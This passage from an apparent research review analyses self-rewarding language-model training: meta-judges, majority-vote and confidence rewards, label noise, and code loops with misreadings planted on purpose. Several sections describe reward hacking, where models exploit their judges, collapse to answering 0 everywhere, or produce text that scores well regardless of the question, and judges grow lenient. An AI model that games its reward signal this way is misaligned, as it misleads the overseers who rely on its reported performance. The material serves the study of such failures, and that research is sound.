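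*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds direct training for the judge. The same model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, takes on a third role as "meta-judge", in which it compares two of its own judgements of one response and picks the better. The winning and losing judgements then become a pair used to train the model's grading. The experiment ran for four iterations and trained the judge in the first two.

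| Stage | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Iteration 1 | 60.1% | 57.7% |
| Iteration 2 | 61.6% | 66.6% |
| Iteration 3 | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Iteration 4 | 64.5% | 63.0% |

The GPT-4 column covers pairs of responses that the judge had picked as its best and worst. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on these pairs rose by about three points, but its agreement with people peaked at the second iteration and ended where it began. According to the paper, this is probably because the model's responses had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test.

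The judge also became more lenient. Its average grade for responses from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two iterations. The meta-judge, which was added to assess the judge's judgements, was biased towards higher grades, and training strengthened that bias. When two judgements gave different grades, it preferred the higher grade 63% of the time in the first iteration and 98% of the time in the second. Higher grades overall need not reward errors, because the loop trains on which response scores higher, but they leave less room at the top of the scale to tell a good response from a flawed one.

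Even a judge that keeps improving needs answers that differ in quality. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran an ordinary self-rewarding loop for four iterations and had an outside model, GPT-4o mini, grade the preferred and rejected responses. The difference between their grades shrank about ninefold. They trace the consequences through the gradient of the DPO loss, which is proportional to

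(1 − σ(r)) × [∇ log π(y₊|x) − ∇ log π(y₋|x)].

Here r measures how much more the model favours the preferred response than the reference copy does. The bracket is the difference between two directions in weight space, one that would make y₊ more likely and one that would make y₋ more likely. When the model represents the two responses almost identically, the two directions are almost the same, so the bracket approaches zero and training stalls.

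A stalled loop stops rewarding errors that the judge accepts, but it also stops correcting any errors. If a model and its judge share a false belief, both responses in a pair will often contain it, and comparing them cannot remove it. So this finding is better evidence that such errors persist than that they fade.

Wang and colleagues restored the contrast between preferred and rejected responses by taking the rejected ones from the original model and the preferred ones from a briefly trained successor. GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's responses to those of a GPT-4 baseline 29.4% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary loop. Neither version made the model less truthful by the one measure they report, TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 50.5% to 51.8% with the ordinary loop and to 54.4% with the modified one. But both versions did much better when an outside judge with 13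 billion parameters replaced the self-judge, so the self-judge had evidently not improved enough to make a better judge redundant.

### Repetition that wears away a bad start

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound in which the influence of a poor starting model decays exponentially with the number of iterations. They present this result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

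Their measure of a poor start is the *policy condition number*,

κₜ = the average over prompts x of 1 / πₜ(yₜ*|x),

where yₜ* is the response to which the model in round t gives the highest probability. A model that gives its favourite response a probability of one half on every prompt has κ = 2. One that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 responses has κ = 1,000. Long responses push κ up quickly: if no word in a 100-word favourite has a probability above 0.9, κ is at least 38,000 or so.

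A high κ makes a single round of training unreliable. The loop learns from n sampled pairs, and if κ is about as large as n, the samples may rarely include the favourite response. Fu and colleagues prove that on some problems any one-round method must leave the model unsure of its favourite on a fraction of prompts on the order of √(κ₀/n), up to logarithmic factors.

Repetition helps because each round makes the model a little more decided, which makes the next round's samples more informative. In their analysis,

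κ_T ≤ U + rᵀ (κ₀ − U), with r ≈ 1 / (1 + √(nc)).

U is the level at which κ settles, and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round. With n = 10,000 samples per round and c = 0.01, r is about 1/11, so the bound's excess over U shrinks elevenfold every round. A rule like this is a *contraction*, meaning that it multiplies the distance from a fixed point by a factor below one. Once the starting model's influence has faded, the remaining failure rate falls in proportion to 1/√n.

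The trouble lies in what counts as failure. The reward in this theory is the model's own log-probability,

rewardₜ(y|x) = log πₜ(y|x),

so the judge approves of a response to the extent that the model was already likely to write it. A model fails on a prompt if it gives its own favourite response too little probability. The correct answer appears nowhere in the definitions, and a model that was certain of a falsehood on every prompt would have a perfect κ of 1.

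It is easy to see what the loop does under ideal conditions, with unlimited samples. If β is again the price of moving away from the current model, the best update raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities. Take a prompt with three possible responses, of which the most likely is wrong:

| Round | Favourite response (wrong) | Right response | Other wrong response | κ |
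|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 58% | 34% | 9% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 73% | 25% | 2% | 1.4 |

The model improves in every round by the theorem's measure, but its chance of a wrong response rises from 65% to 75%. This is the same kind of entrenchment that He and colleagues derived for majority votes. If the right response had been the one that started at 40%, the chance of an error would have fallen from 60% to 27%. The theorem therefore describes errors that fade, but only on prompts where the model's favourite response was right from the start.

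The claim about poor starting models also has a problem. Because c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The bound on the failure rate contains a term proportional to √κ₀, which decays, and a term proportional to 1/√c, which does not, so the decaying term is never the larger one. A very uncertain starting model makes c small, which keeps the bound loose however many rounds follow.

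Fu and colleagues defend the log-probability reward with experiments in which it outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Their proof does not cover a judge, such as Yuan's, that reads an answer and writes a grade. Such a judge could rightly or wrongly rank a less likely response above a more likely one.

### Wrong labels that cancel across a batch

The calculation above, like He and colleagues' theorem, treats each question separately. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue against this because each training step applies the summed gradients of a whole batch to shared weights. In their tests of three models with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. So one wrong label barely changes the model's answer to that question, and wrong labels matter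 only if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

They compare the update from majority-vote rewards with the one that correct labels would have produced from the same answers:

G_vote = (1 − λ) G_true + E,

where E is at right angles to G_true. The fraction λ is *shrinkage*, the part of the correct update that the vote fails to deliver. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, so the model moves more slowly in the right direction. *Misdirection*, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_true, and it turns the update away from where correct labels would have sent it. Wilson and colleagues derive

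R² = ε × (sₑ²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong majority answer. The typical size of one question's contribution is sₑ for the sideways errors and s_g for the correct gradients. The average alignment between two different questions' contributions is ρₑ for the errors and ρ_g for the correct gradients, where 0 means no common direction.

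The formula rests on how steps add up. A hundred steps of equal length in random directions typically end about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction end a hundred away. Correct gradients share a direction, because much of what helps with one maths problem helps with others, so in large batches their sum grows in proportion to B. If errors share no direction (ρₑ = 0), their sum grows only with the square root of the number of wrong labels, and R falls towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If ρₑ is above zero, R never falls below a floor of

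ε × (sₑ/s_g) × √(ρₑ/ρ_g).

Suppose that 30% of questions have wrong labels, that errors and correct gradients are equally large, and that ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors share no common direction, R is 0.22 for a batch of 256 and 0.02 for a batch of 25,600. If the errors are as aligned as the correct gradients, R is 0.35 for the smaller batch and 0.30 for the larger, and increasing the batch size further does not reduce it.

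If each reward is flipped independently with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) × G_true, so the flips only shrink the update. This agrees with Rad and colleagues, whose J equals 1 − 2ε for such flips.

### Measuring the directions

Wilson and colleagues tested the theory on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a set of maths problems sixteen times, and the researchers stored a compressed gradient for every answer. They could then compute the update any reward would have produced, without sampling new answers.

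Even two updates from correct labels differ if they come from different problems, so Wilson and colleagues first measured that difference. They split the problems into halves and calculated the cosine between the correct-label updates from each half, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 across the models. When they replaced the correct labels in one half with majority votes, the cosine hardly changed. It went from 0.842 to 0.834 for the smallest Qwen model, and the largest drop was from 0.438 to 0.399, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. After correcting for the noise of sampling problems, they estimated the cosine between the vote's update and the correct one at 0.997 to 1.013, where values above 1 reflect estimation error. No 95% interval extended below 0.92.

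Wrong labels can cancel out or fade partly because they produce fewer wrong rewards than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote run in which, at the start, only 37% of the labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were correct. On a hard question, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so most of them don't match the wrong majority answer and correctly receive no reward.

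To separate the rate of errors from their direction, Wilson and colleagues then corrupted correct rewards on purpose. They flipped some at random and others by a rule that rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. For the smallest Qwen model, the corrected cosines with the true update were:

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
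| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping labels at random left the direction of the update intact even at a rate of 30%, although the estimate at that rate is noisy. Flipping labels by the length rule at the same rate turned the update slightly against the true direction. The errors under the length rule were several times more aligned with one another than the correct gradients were, while the majority vote's errors were no more aligned than those of a random reward.

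Rewards that favour one kind of answer on every question also fell short. A confidence reward adjusted for answer length scored 0.97 on this model but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. A learned reward model scored 0.98 even though its errors were strongly aligned, which suggests that a shared bias does little damage when it is small relative to the useful signal. The comparison did not include a model prompted to grade its own answers, so it leaves the original kind of self-rewarding judge untested.

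The training run that followed gives the best evidence that errors can fade. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of those 66, or 20%, when resampling alone would have changed about 7%. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that started out right became wrong. Training on some problems corrected mistakes on others, which cannot happen in a theory where each question has its own separate probabilities.

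### Why the match is only local

Similar updates at each step still produced different models. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, a vote among 64 answers was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after 20 steps on majority votes and 84.5% after 20 steps on correct labels. Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap, so Wilson and colleagues conclude that something other than misdirected updates at individual steps must cause it.

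One possibility is that errors add up over time. Across nine steps of the run, the vote's errors had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the correct gradients. This weak alignment made the errors accumulate slightly faster than a random walk.

The run also shows a sign that training amplified errors. On the training problems, the gap between the average vote reward and the model's true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while in the run with correct labels it stayed at 9 or 10. Undetected error is at least as large as this gap, so by the end at least 15% of the answers were wrong but rewarded. Accuracy on other problems rose at the same time, so a model can evidently improve on new questions while its errors on old ones become entrenched.

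The cosines leave out questions on which correct labels give no update. This happens, for example, when all sixteen answers are wrong, because no answer is better than the rest, but the vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, correct labels gave no update on 92 of the first 256 questions. Including these questions left the corrected cosine almost unchanged at 0.985, so their errors also seem to lack a common direction. But it raised misdirection in the actual batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

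The run was also short and used each problem at most once. Its 26 steps of 256 problems covered less than a quarter of the 29,000 available. Wilson and colleagues expect self-given labels to do worse when training repeats the same questions enough for errors to accumulate. Gupta and Joshi report that majority-vote training collapsed in several other studies, some with much longer runs.

Labels built from a model's own mistakes provide a further test of the cancellation argument. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes them from random wrong labels and argues that real label noise is often systematic. Gupta and Joshi report that training on such labels lowered accuracy across five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss grew steadily with the error rate, and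 the cancellation argument would not predict that from misdirection alone. Shrinkage could explain part of it, since weaker updates make less progress in a fixed number of steps. Nobody measured the alignment of these errors, so the result does not settle whether they cancel out.

### Which blind spots should do harm

The three views differ on what happens when a judge always accepts certain wrong answers. Those answers should usually become more common under the amplification view and stay about as common as they were under the persistence view. Under Wilson and colleagues' theory, the outcome depends on whether the accepted errors are coherent, meaning that they push the weights in a common direction across many questions. Unrelated arithmetic slips should mostly cancel, but a habit of reading "at most" as "below" should not, because every question with that phrase pushes the weights the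 same way.

Egashira and colleagues came close to testing this, though they used a faulty checker instead of a self-judge and did not measure gradients. In one run, their checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. They then halved the range, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers, yet training ended worse, especially for one of the two models. Errors on both sides can offset one another, and without that offset the model learns to overestimate or underestimate.

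They repeated their keyword experiment with many different short phrases. Phrases that were rare at the start and tended to appear in worse-than-average answers became rarer and did no damage, even though the checker rewarded them every time. So a common direction is not enough to make errors harmful if the model seldom makes them at the start. With this condition added, the theory predicts that if two judges accept equally many wrong answers, the one whose accepted errors are coherent will do more harm, provided the model already makes those errors often enough for training to reinforce them.

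## Reasoning: do accepted wrong answers increase over iterations?

School mathematics is a good test of the three views because each problem has one correct numerical answer, so researchers can count the wrong answers the judge accepts, which would otherwise go unnoticed. Zhou counted them most directly.

### A model that judges its own sums

Zhou trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on problems from GSM8K. In each iteration, the model answered each of 128 problems four times. The same model then read each answer with its brief working, scored its correctness from 0 to 1, and accepted it if the score was at least 0.5. An accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem formed a training pair for DPO. Zhou used a hidden answer key only to audit the model's answers to held-out problems.

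Zhou also suppressed the model's reasoning by switching off its extended thinking and asking for only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. This kept accuracy near 20% on problems that the 4-billion-parameter model gets right 93% of the time when it solves them independently as a judge. He did this deliberately to give the judge many errors it could miss, without changing the task.

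On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's judge accepted 71.6% of answers in the first iteration and 93.8% in the second, averaged over three random seeds. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. For the one seed that Zhou reports judge by judge, the false acceptance rate f rose from 0.651 to 0.906. Undetected error, q × f, rose from 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.52 to about 0.798 × 0.906 = 0.72.

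The total number of wrong answers barely changed, from 79 to 80 of every 100, but the judge went from rejecting about 28 of them to rejecting about 8. Accepted wrong answers therefore increased because the judge rejected fewer of them. This seed was also the mildest case of the three. The judge–truth gap, a lower bound on undetected error, averaged 73.5 points across the seeds.

The same thing happened at every model size. The table uses a smaller and slightly easier set of 128 problems. The "before" column is q times f, and the "after" column is the gap, which is a lower limit.

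| Parameters | Right before | Right after | Undetected error before | Undetected error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.0% | 15.9% | 55% | at least 63% |
| 4 billion | 30.5% | 29.9% | 45% | at least 61% |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 33.1% | 30% | at least 62% |
| 14 billion | 42.2% | 39.1% | 35% | at least 53% |

The frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more wrong answers. Its f rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The accepted wrong answers were tidily structured but contained arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than before, so the model had not simply learned to pad its answers.

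### Why the rise levelled off

Zhou extended the experiment to five iterations with three seeds. Acceptance rose to about 90% early on and then stayed there, while accuracy showed no clear change. These results don't support the idea that each iteration adds as many undetected errors as the last.

The plateau occurs partly because undetected error has little room to rise. With 80% of answers wrong and 72% both wrong and accepted, it can rise by only 8 more points unless accuracy falls. The loop also runs short of training pairs as the judge accepts more answers. If the judge accepted each answer independently with probability 0.716, about 73% of problems would yield a pair from four answers, compared with only about 23% at 0.938. The true figures are probably lower, since answers to the same problem tend to pass or fail together.

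### What the control and the easier settings add

In the control mentioned earlier, which took its rewards from the answer key, accuracy rose by three points and the judge–truth gap moved by less than one. In the matching run with the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. Even with perfect labels, this short training taught the model little, so flat accuracy in the self-judged run is only weak evidence of harm, and the main evidence is the rise in f.

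When Zhou let the models reason at length, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points. The judge was still poor, but there were few wrong answers for it to accept, so the gap stayed small. In a single-seed run on a harder variant of the test, the 4-billion-parameter model's judge accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but only about 16% of answers had been wrong to begin with.

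This limits how far the headline figure generalizes, because a developer would not normally stop a model from reasoning on problems it can solve. The result matters most for problems so hard that a model gets most of them wrong even with full reasoning, and Zhou did not run his training loop on such problems.

The effect also varied by model family and was weaker when Llama 3.1 8B acted as both model and judge. Zhou attributes this to a strict judge, which accepted only 13% of wrong answers at the start. That explanation is not fully convincing, because the 8B Qwen model had the strictest of the three frozen Qwen judges yet ended with the highest false acceptance rate.

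With Google's Gemma 3 12B, three of five seeds showed inflation. In those three, f rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 while accuracy stayed the same, which implies that undetected error rose from about 41% to between 57% and 63%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly, which could be chance. Across all five seeds, acceptance rose by about 9 points, less than half the rise for the Qwen model. All five runs used the same starting model, judge and method, so chance in sampling and training determined whether the loop led to wrong answers that the judge accepted.

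### When total errors grow too

In Zhou's runs, the number of errors stayed constant while the judge caught fewer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found cases in which errors increased and the judge also got worse at catching them. He used GRPO and a separate, fixed judge to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to write full solutions to GSM8K problems. This is not a self-rewarding loop, but it shows how the answers change during training when the judge stays the same.

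None of the 12 pairings of model and judge raised accuracy on held-out problems by more than four points on average, while acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. The pairing closest to self-judgement used a judge of the same size and family as the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy fell from 61% to 43% over 150 steps, and acceptance rose from 78% to 99%. The share of answers that were wrong but accepted must therefore have risen from at most 39%, the share that were wrong at the start, to at least 56%. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter judge ended up accepting almost every answer from a model that was right 2% of the time.

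One accepted solution correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but in the last step it adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave it a score of 0.82. All the other steps are correct, and nothing about the text looks odd.

The timing resembled Zhou's, with f rising sharply in every pairing within about the first 50 steps. Between steps 101 and 150, f averaged about 0.5 under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and between 0.76 and 0.99 under the other judges. When true answers were used as the reward, the larger model gained about five points of accuracy, so the judge caused that model's lack of progress in the judged runs. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with true answers.

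A prompted judge does not always become less reliable as training continues. He et al. trained two Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. The share of rewards that matched the truth dipped at around step 200, as the model began to exploit the judge, but then recovered and settled above one half. The true success rate rose throughout. Countdown solutions are unusually easy to judge because a proposed expression contains everything needed to check it, whereas a judge may have to solve a word problem again to notice a wrong answer. Even so, the smaller model succeeded with only one of two grading prompts.

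### Votes and confidence: early gains, then a fall

Majority voting works well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own majority answers from 32 samples per problem. On two of three training sets, the model matched the peak accuracy of one trained on true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then dropped steeply as the reward jumped.

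He et al. found the same rise and fall with DAPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They compared majority voting with four confidence-based rewards, tuning each separately. They concluded that the settings affected when training went wrong but rarely whether it did. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways:

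- Majority voting, and the confidence reward that measures how far the next-word probabilities are from even, declined slowly.
- A reward equal to the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one.
- Two rewards based on average uncertainty per word produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

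In the last two failures, the model learned to produce a kind of text that scores well whatever the question, and its accuracy fell as a side effect. These failures have little to do with blind spots about mathematics.

How soon a model fails depends on its earlier training. In He and colleagues' runs, a basic Llama model failed within 40 steps, while a small Qwen model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics, and that the confidence reward they tested eventually failed in every setting.

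### What happens to a single wrong answer

Averages over thousands of problems cannot show whether training corrects errors or entrenches them. He et al. therefore trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems separately, for 100 rounds, with a confidence reward. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong and the model assigned it higher probability, which is the sharpening that their theorem predicts. On two problems the preferred answer changed from wrong to right, and on one it changed from right to wrong.

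Effects on other problems were more encouraging. He and colleagues trained on six problems, one at a time, where the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Each time, the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on changed from wrong to right. But the answers to the same two problems had also become correct in the previous experiment, so the model was probably already close to solving them, and almost any sharpening might have been enough.

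A larger run by He and colleagues is more persuasive. They selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes, then trained the model on them by majority vote. Nearly every answer rewarded in training was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the answer key and the model's samples were converging on the wrong answers. Yet its accuracy rose on two sets of competition problems outside the training data. Wilson and colleagues would expect this if the wrong labels pushed the weights in unrelated directions.

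Wang and colleagues, whose analysis of majority votes appeared earlier, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from a 2025 competition and tested it on the same problems. Almost all of its majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, agreement among its samples approached 100% and its accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so this outcome is most likely on the hardest problems.

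Voting can still help on the trained problems when the right answer wins often enough. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *From the Inside Out* that a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.5% to 22.1% on the 2024 edition of the same competition after training on its votes. But agreement rose much faster than in a run with true labels, and accuracy stopped improving once agreement neared its ceiling at around step 125.

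Studies that track label accuracy over several rounds have found conflicting trends. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of the model's own labels rose steadily over three iterations. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell over five rounds, to 35%. But AERO's model also writes its own questions, and these became harder each round, so we would expect label accuracy to fall even if the model were improving.

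### One answer to every question

Rahman and colleagues show two responses from a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One question asks how much sugar is needed to make a solution, and the model's working reaches the correct 68.4 grams. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel, and the working contains the correct formula. Both times, the model then gives 0 as its final answer. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other samples also gave 0.

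Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar ending, in which the model wrote a near-random string of words followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. They point out that a majority vote rewards only agreement, so a model that always gives the same answer gets the highest possible reward. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the number of different answers in each batch of problems dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed.

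By the formula, this is an extreme case of growth. Nearly every answer is wrong and nearly every wrong answer earns a reward, so q × f approaches 1. In the growth that Zhou measured, by contrast, the model gave wrong answers that a reader could mistake for solutions, and the judge became worse at telling them apart from right ones. Here the model's working contains the right answers about sugar and wheels, but its final answer is 0, which guarantees agreement whether or not the model solves the problem.

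A growing blind spot and a collapse to one answer also call for different explanations. A blind spot can grow on one kind of error while the model still answers other questions normally, whereas a collapse affects all questions, including those on which the vote used to be right. Either could produce falling accuracy and rising reward, so an experiment that reports only those two results can't distinguish between them.

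### Freezing the labels

Shafayat and colleagues ran a test that helps separate them. They had the original model vote on every training problem, stored the winning answers, and trained on those fixed labels instead of taking a new vote at each step. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary loop's peak.

Frozen labels still reward the wrong answer on every problem where the original majority was wrong, and a model that learned them perfectly would repeat all of those errors. But the labels differ from problem to problem, so a model that answers 0 to everything gets almost no reward. The experiment therefore suggests that the collapse requires labels that change with the model, and that wrong labels alone do not cause it. With frozen labels, the amplification argument's premise that the next judge inherits the change no longer holds.

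Rahman and colleagues' tests with false labels suggest the same thing. They replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer and kept these fixed. On mathematics and science, Qwen models retained their gains with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong. Fixed errors can do damage, but in these runs a model with suitable earlier training could keep its gains despite many of them.

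Two other changes kept training stable without fixing the labels. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they could identify by how strongly the model's samples agreed, and avoided collapse through three passes. Ye and colleagues masked the words of the final answer so that the update did not act on them directly, and the model could raise its reward only by changing its reasoning. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model then averaged 35.2% across nine tests, compared with 35.6% when trained on true labels. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward, so the masking may not explain the whole result.

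### What longer runs would have to measure

Zhou's longest run had five iterations of at most 96 update steps each, for a total of at most 480. The most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Steps in the two methods are not equivalent, but a plateau over five iterations is too short to rule out a later fall in accuracy.

In a longer run, researchers would need to use a fixed set of problems with a hidden answer key and record, at every iteration, the share of answers that are wrong and the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends evaluating a model's ability separately from the reliability of its feedback. The problems would need to stay equally hard, or the trend would be as difficult to interpret as AERO's. Some should come from the training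 data and some from outside it, since He and colleagues' results went in opposite directions on the two.

Accuracy should be measured both on randomly sampled answers and on answers built by taking the most likely next word each time, because sampled accuracy alone can make an improvement look larger than it is. In two of Wang's pairings, sampled accuracy rose by 13 and 23 points within 50 training steps. When the model took the most likely word each time, accuracy rose by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, which could be chance. Most of the rise in sampled accuracy was therefore sharpening.

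Researchers would also need to grade every iteration's answers with a frozen copy of the first judge, as Zhou did. They could detect a collapse to a single answer by counting the different final answers across problems. The Gemma result is also a reason to run more seeds than usual. If inflation occurs in three runs out of five, a study with three seeds has about a one in five chance of finding it in every run and about a one in sixteen chance of finding it in none.

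## Code: what happens when a model writes its own tests and answer keys

In Zhou's mathematics experiments, only a hidden answer key revealed the accepted errors. With code, an interpreter can run a program and return a result that doesn't depend on the model's opinion of it. Researchers often describe loops that use an interpreter as "grounded", but the interpreter provides an outside check only for some kinds of question.

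Python's rounding function turns 54.5 into 54 because it rounds a tie to the nearest even number, but the small model Qwen3-4B-Base predicts 55. It gave the wrong answer in 61% of samples on questions where this mistake matters. Chauhan and colleagues had the model write short programs and predict their output, ran the programs, and trained the model on the predictions that matched the real output. After three rounds, the mistake appeared in 4% of samples. A control that never trained on programs affected by the mistake ended at 37% in one run and 56% in another. Running the code corrected the mistake because the model's predictions had no effect on the interpreter.

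Other questions are about what the code should do, so the answer key depends on how the model reads the question, as in the earlier example of "at most 10". In the list 4, 7, 10, 12, three prices are at most 10. If the model reads "at most" as "less than", the interpreter runs its program correctly but prints 2, which becomes the key. When the same model answers the question, it makes the same mistake and earns the reward, while the loop rejects any sample that counts the 10.

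### Planting a misreading

Chauhan and colleagues created this situation on purpose. They fine-tuned the model to read "at most n" as "less than n" and to count positions from zero, so that "the 3rd smallest" meant the fourth smallest. They trained a weak version and a strong version, and the strong one used five times as many examples and went through them twice. The strong version misread "at most" in about 92% of samples and the weak version in about 75%. Both misread "k-th smallest" almost every time.

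In each round of the loop, the model received 3,000 requests for tasks. For each, it wrote a one-sentence specification, a program to carry it out, and one input. The same model then predicted the output eight times, seeing only the specification and the input. If one to seven of the predictions matched the answer key, up to two of the matching solutions went into training.

For a task to push the model directly towards the right reading, three things must hold:

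1. The model writes a task on which the misreading gives a wrong answer.
2. The answer key for that task is right.
3. At least one of the eight predictions matches the key, and at least one does not.

In one condition of the experiment, the answer key came from running the model's own program. In another, it came from running the program that the original model, which did not have the planted misreadings, wrote for the same specification. A control condition left out tasks on the two planted topics.

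In the first round of one strongly planted run, the model wrote 431 "at most" tasks that the researchers could check. The limit was in the list every time, so the misreading always gave a wrong answer. The model's own program produced the answer key, which contained that wrong answer for all 431 tasks. The table shows the results after three rounds, on separate test questions where the limit was also in the list. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers, then the percentage that followed the misreading.

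| Run | Before the loop | Own programs as key | No "at most" tasks | Independent programs as key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, first seed | 3 / 92 | 0 / 81 | 2 / 91 | 58 / 26 |
| Strong, second seed | 3 / 91 | 1 / 81 | 2 / 91 | 28 / 58 |
| Weak, first seed | 5 / 75 | 2 / 83 | 4 / 61 | 23 / 61 |
| Weak, second seed | 5 / 75 | 3 / 88 | 4 / 71 | 29 / 55 |

When the answer keys came from the model's own programs, the share of right answers never rose above 3%. Chauhan and colleagues admit that this result is close to a check on their own set-up, because they had planted the misreading by teaching the model to write programs that contained it.

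The effect on the misreading itself was less predictable. The model's own keys mark exactly the misread answers as right, so on these questions the share of misread answers is the undetected error, q × f. This share grew by 8 and 13 points in the weakly planted runs but shrank by about 10 points in the strongly planted ones. The drop did not improve accuracy, because other wrong answers replaced the misread ones. In the weak runs, other wrong answers became rarer. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the model kept the same misreading but made fewer counting mistakes.

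The filter may explain part of the difference, because it drops tasks on which the model matches its own key eight times out of eight. A model that is nearly certain of its misreading will often do so. In the first round, 90 "at most" tasks entered training in a weak run but only 22 in a strong one. A loop may therefore reinforce a weakly held false belief more than a firmly held one, which also has little room left to grow.

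Independent keys raised the share of right answers to between 23% and 58%, and one run that continued for six rounds reached 88%. These figures are an upper limit on what independence can achieve, because the researchers knew that the model writing the keys lacked the planted misreading. A developer who doesn't know what a model gets wrong cannot choose a key writer that way. Even this key writer made the "k-th smallest" mistake on its own in 5% to 8% of those tasks in the strong runs and 26% to 34% in the weak ones.

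### When the right answer is too rare to reward

Training hardly changed how often the model misread "k-th smallest", although the independent key was right on 395 of 428 tasks in the first round of a strong run. After six rounds, the model still misread the phrase in 96% of samples.

The obstacle was the third condition. If the model gives the right answer once in 1,000 samples, the chance that at least one of eight samples is right is 0.8%. At one in 100 the chance is 8%, and at one in ten it is 57%. In that first round, only one "k-th smallest" task got through the filter. A correct outside key can reward only answers the model produces, so it has the least effect on the errors the model makes most consistently. GRPO has the same problem, because it learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail.

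Once right answers start to appear, progress can speed up. In the run that reached 58%, the number of "at most" tasks that entered training rose from 9 to 38, 76 and then 114, as each round made right answers more common. A second strong run started with more such tasks, 17, but stalled at around 25 and reached only 28%. In a later experiment, the "k-th smallest" misreading suddenly began to decline after only eight tasks on it had entered training, and fell to 61%. This happened in a single run, and Chauhan and colleagues do not know why.

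### Corrections that overshoot

The successful corrections had a side effect. After training with independent keys, the model began to miscount lists that did not contain the limit, which it had usually counted correctly before. Its answers often fitted a rule that counts everything up to and including the first value at or above the limit. With a limit of 10, the three rules give these counts:

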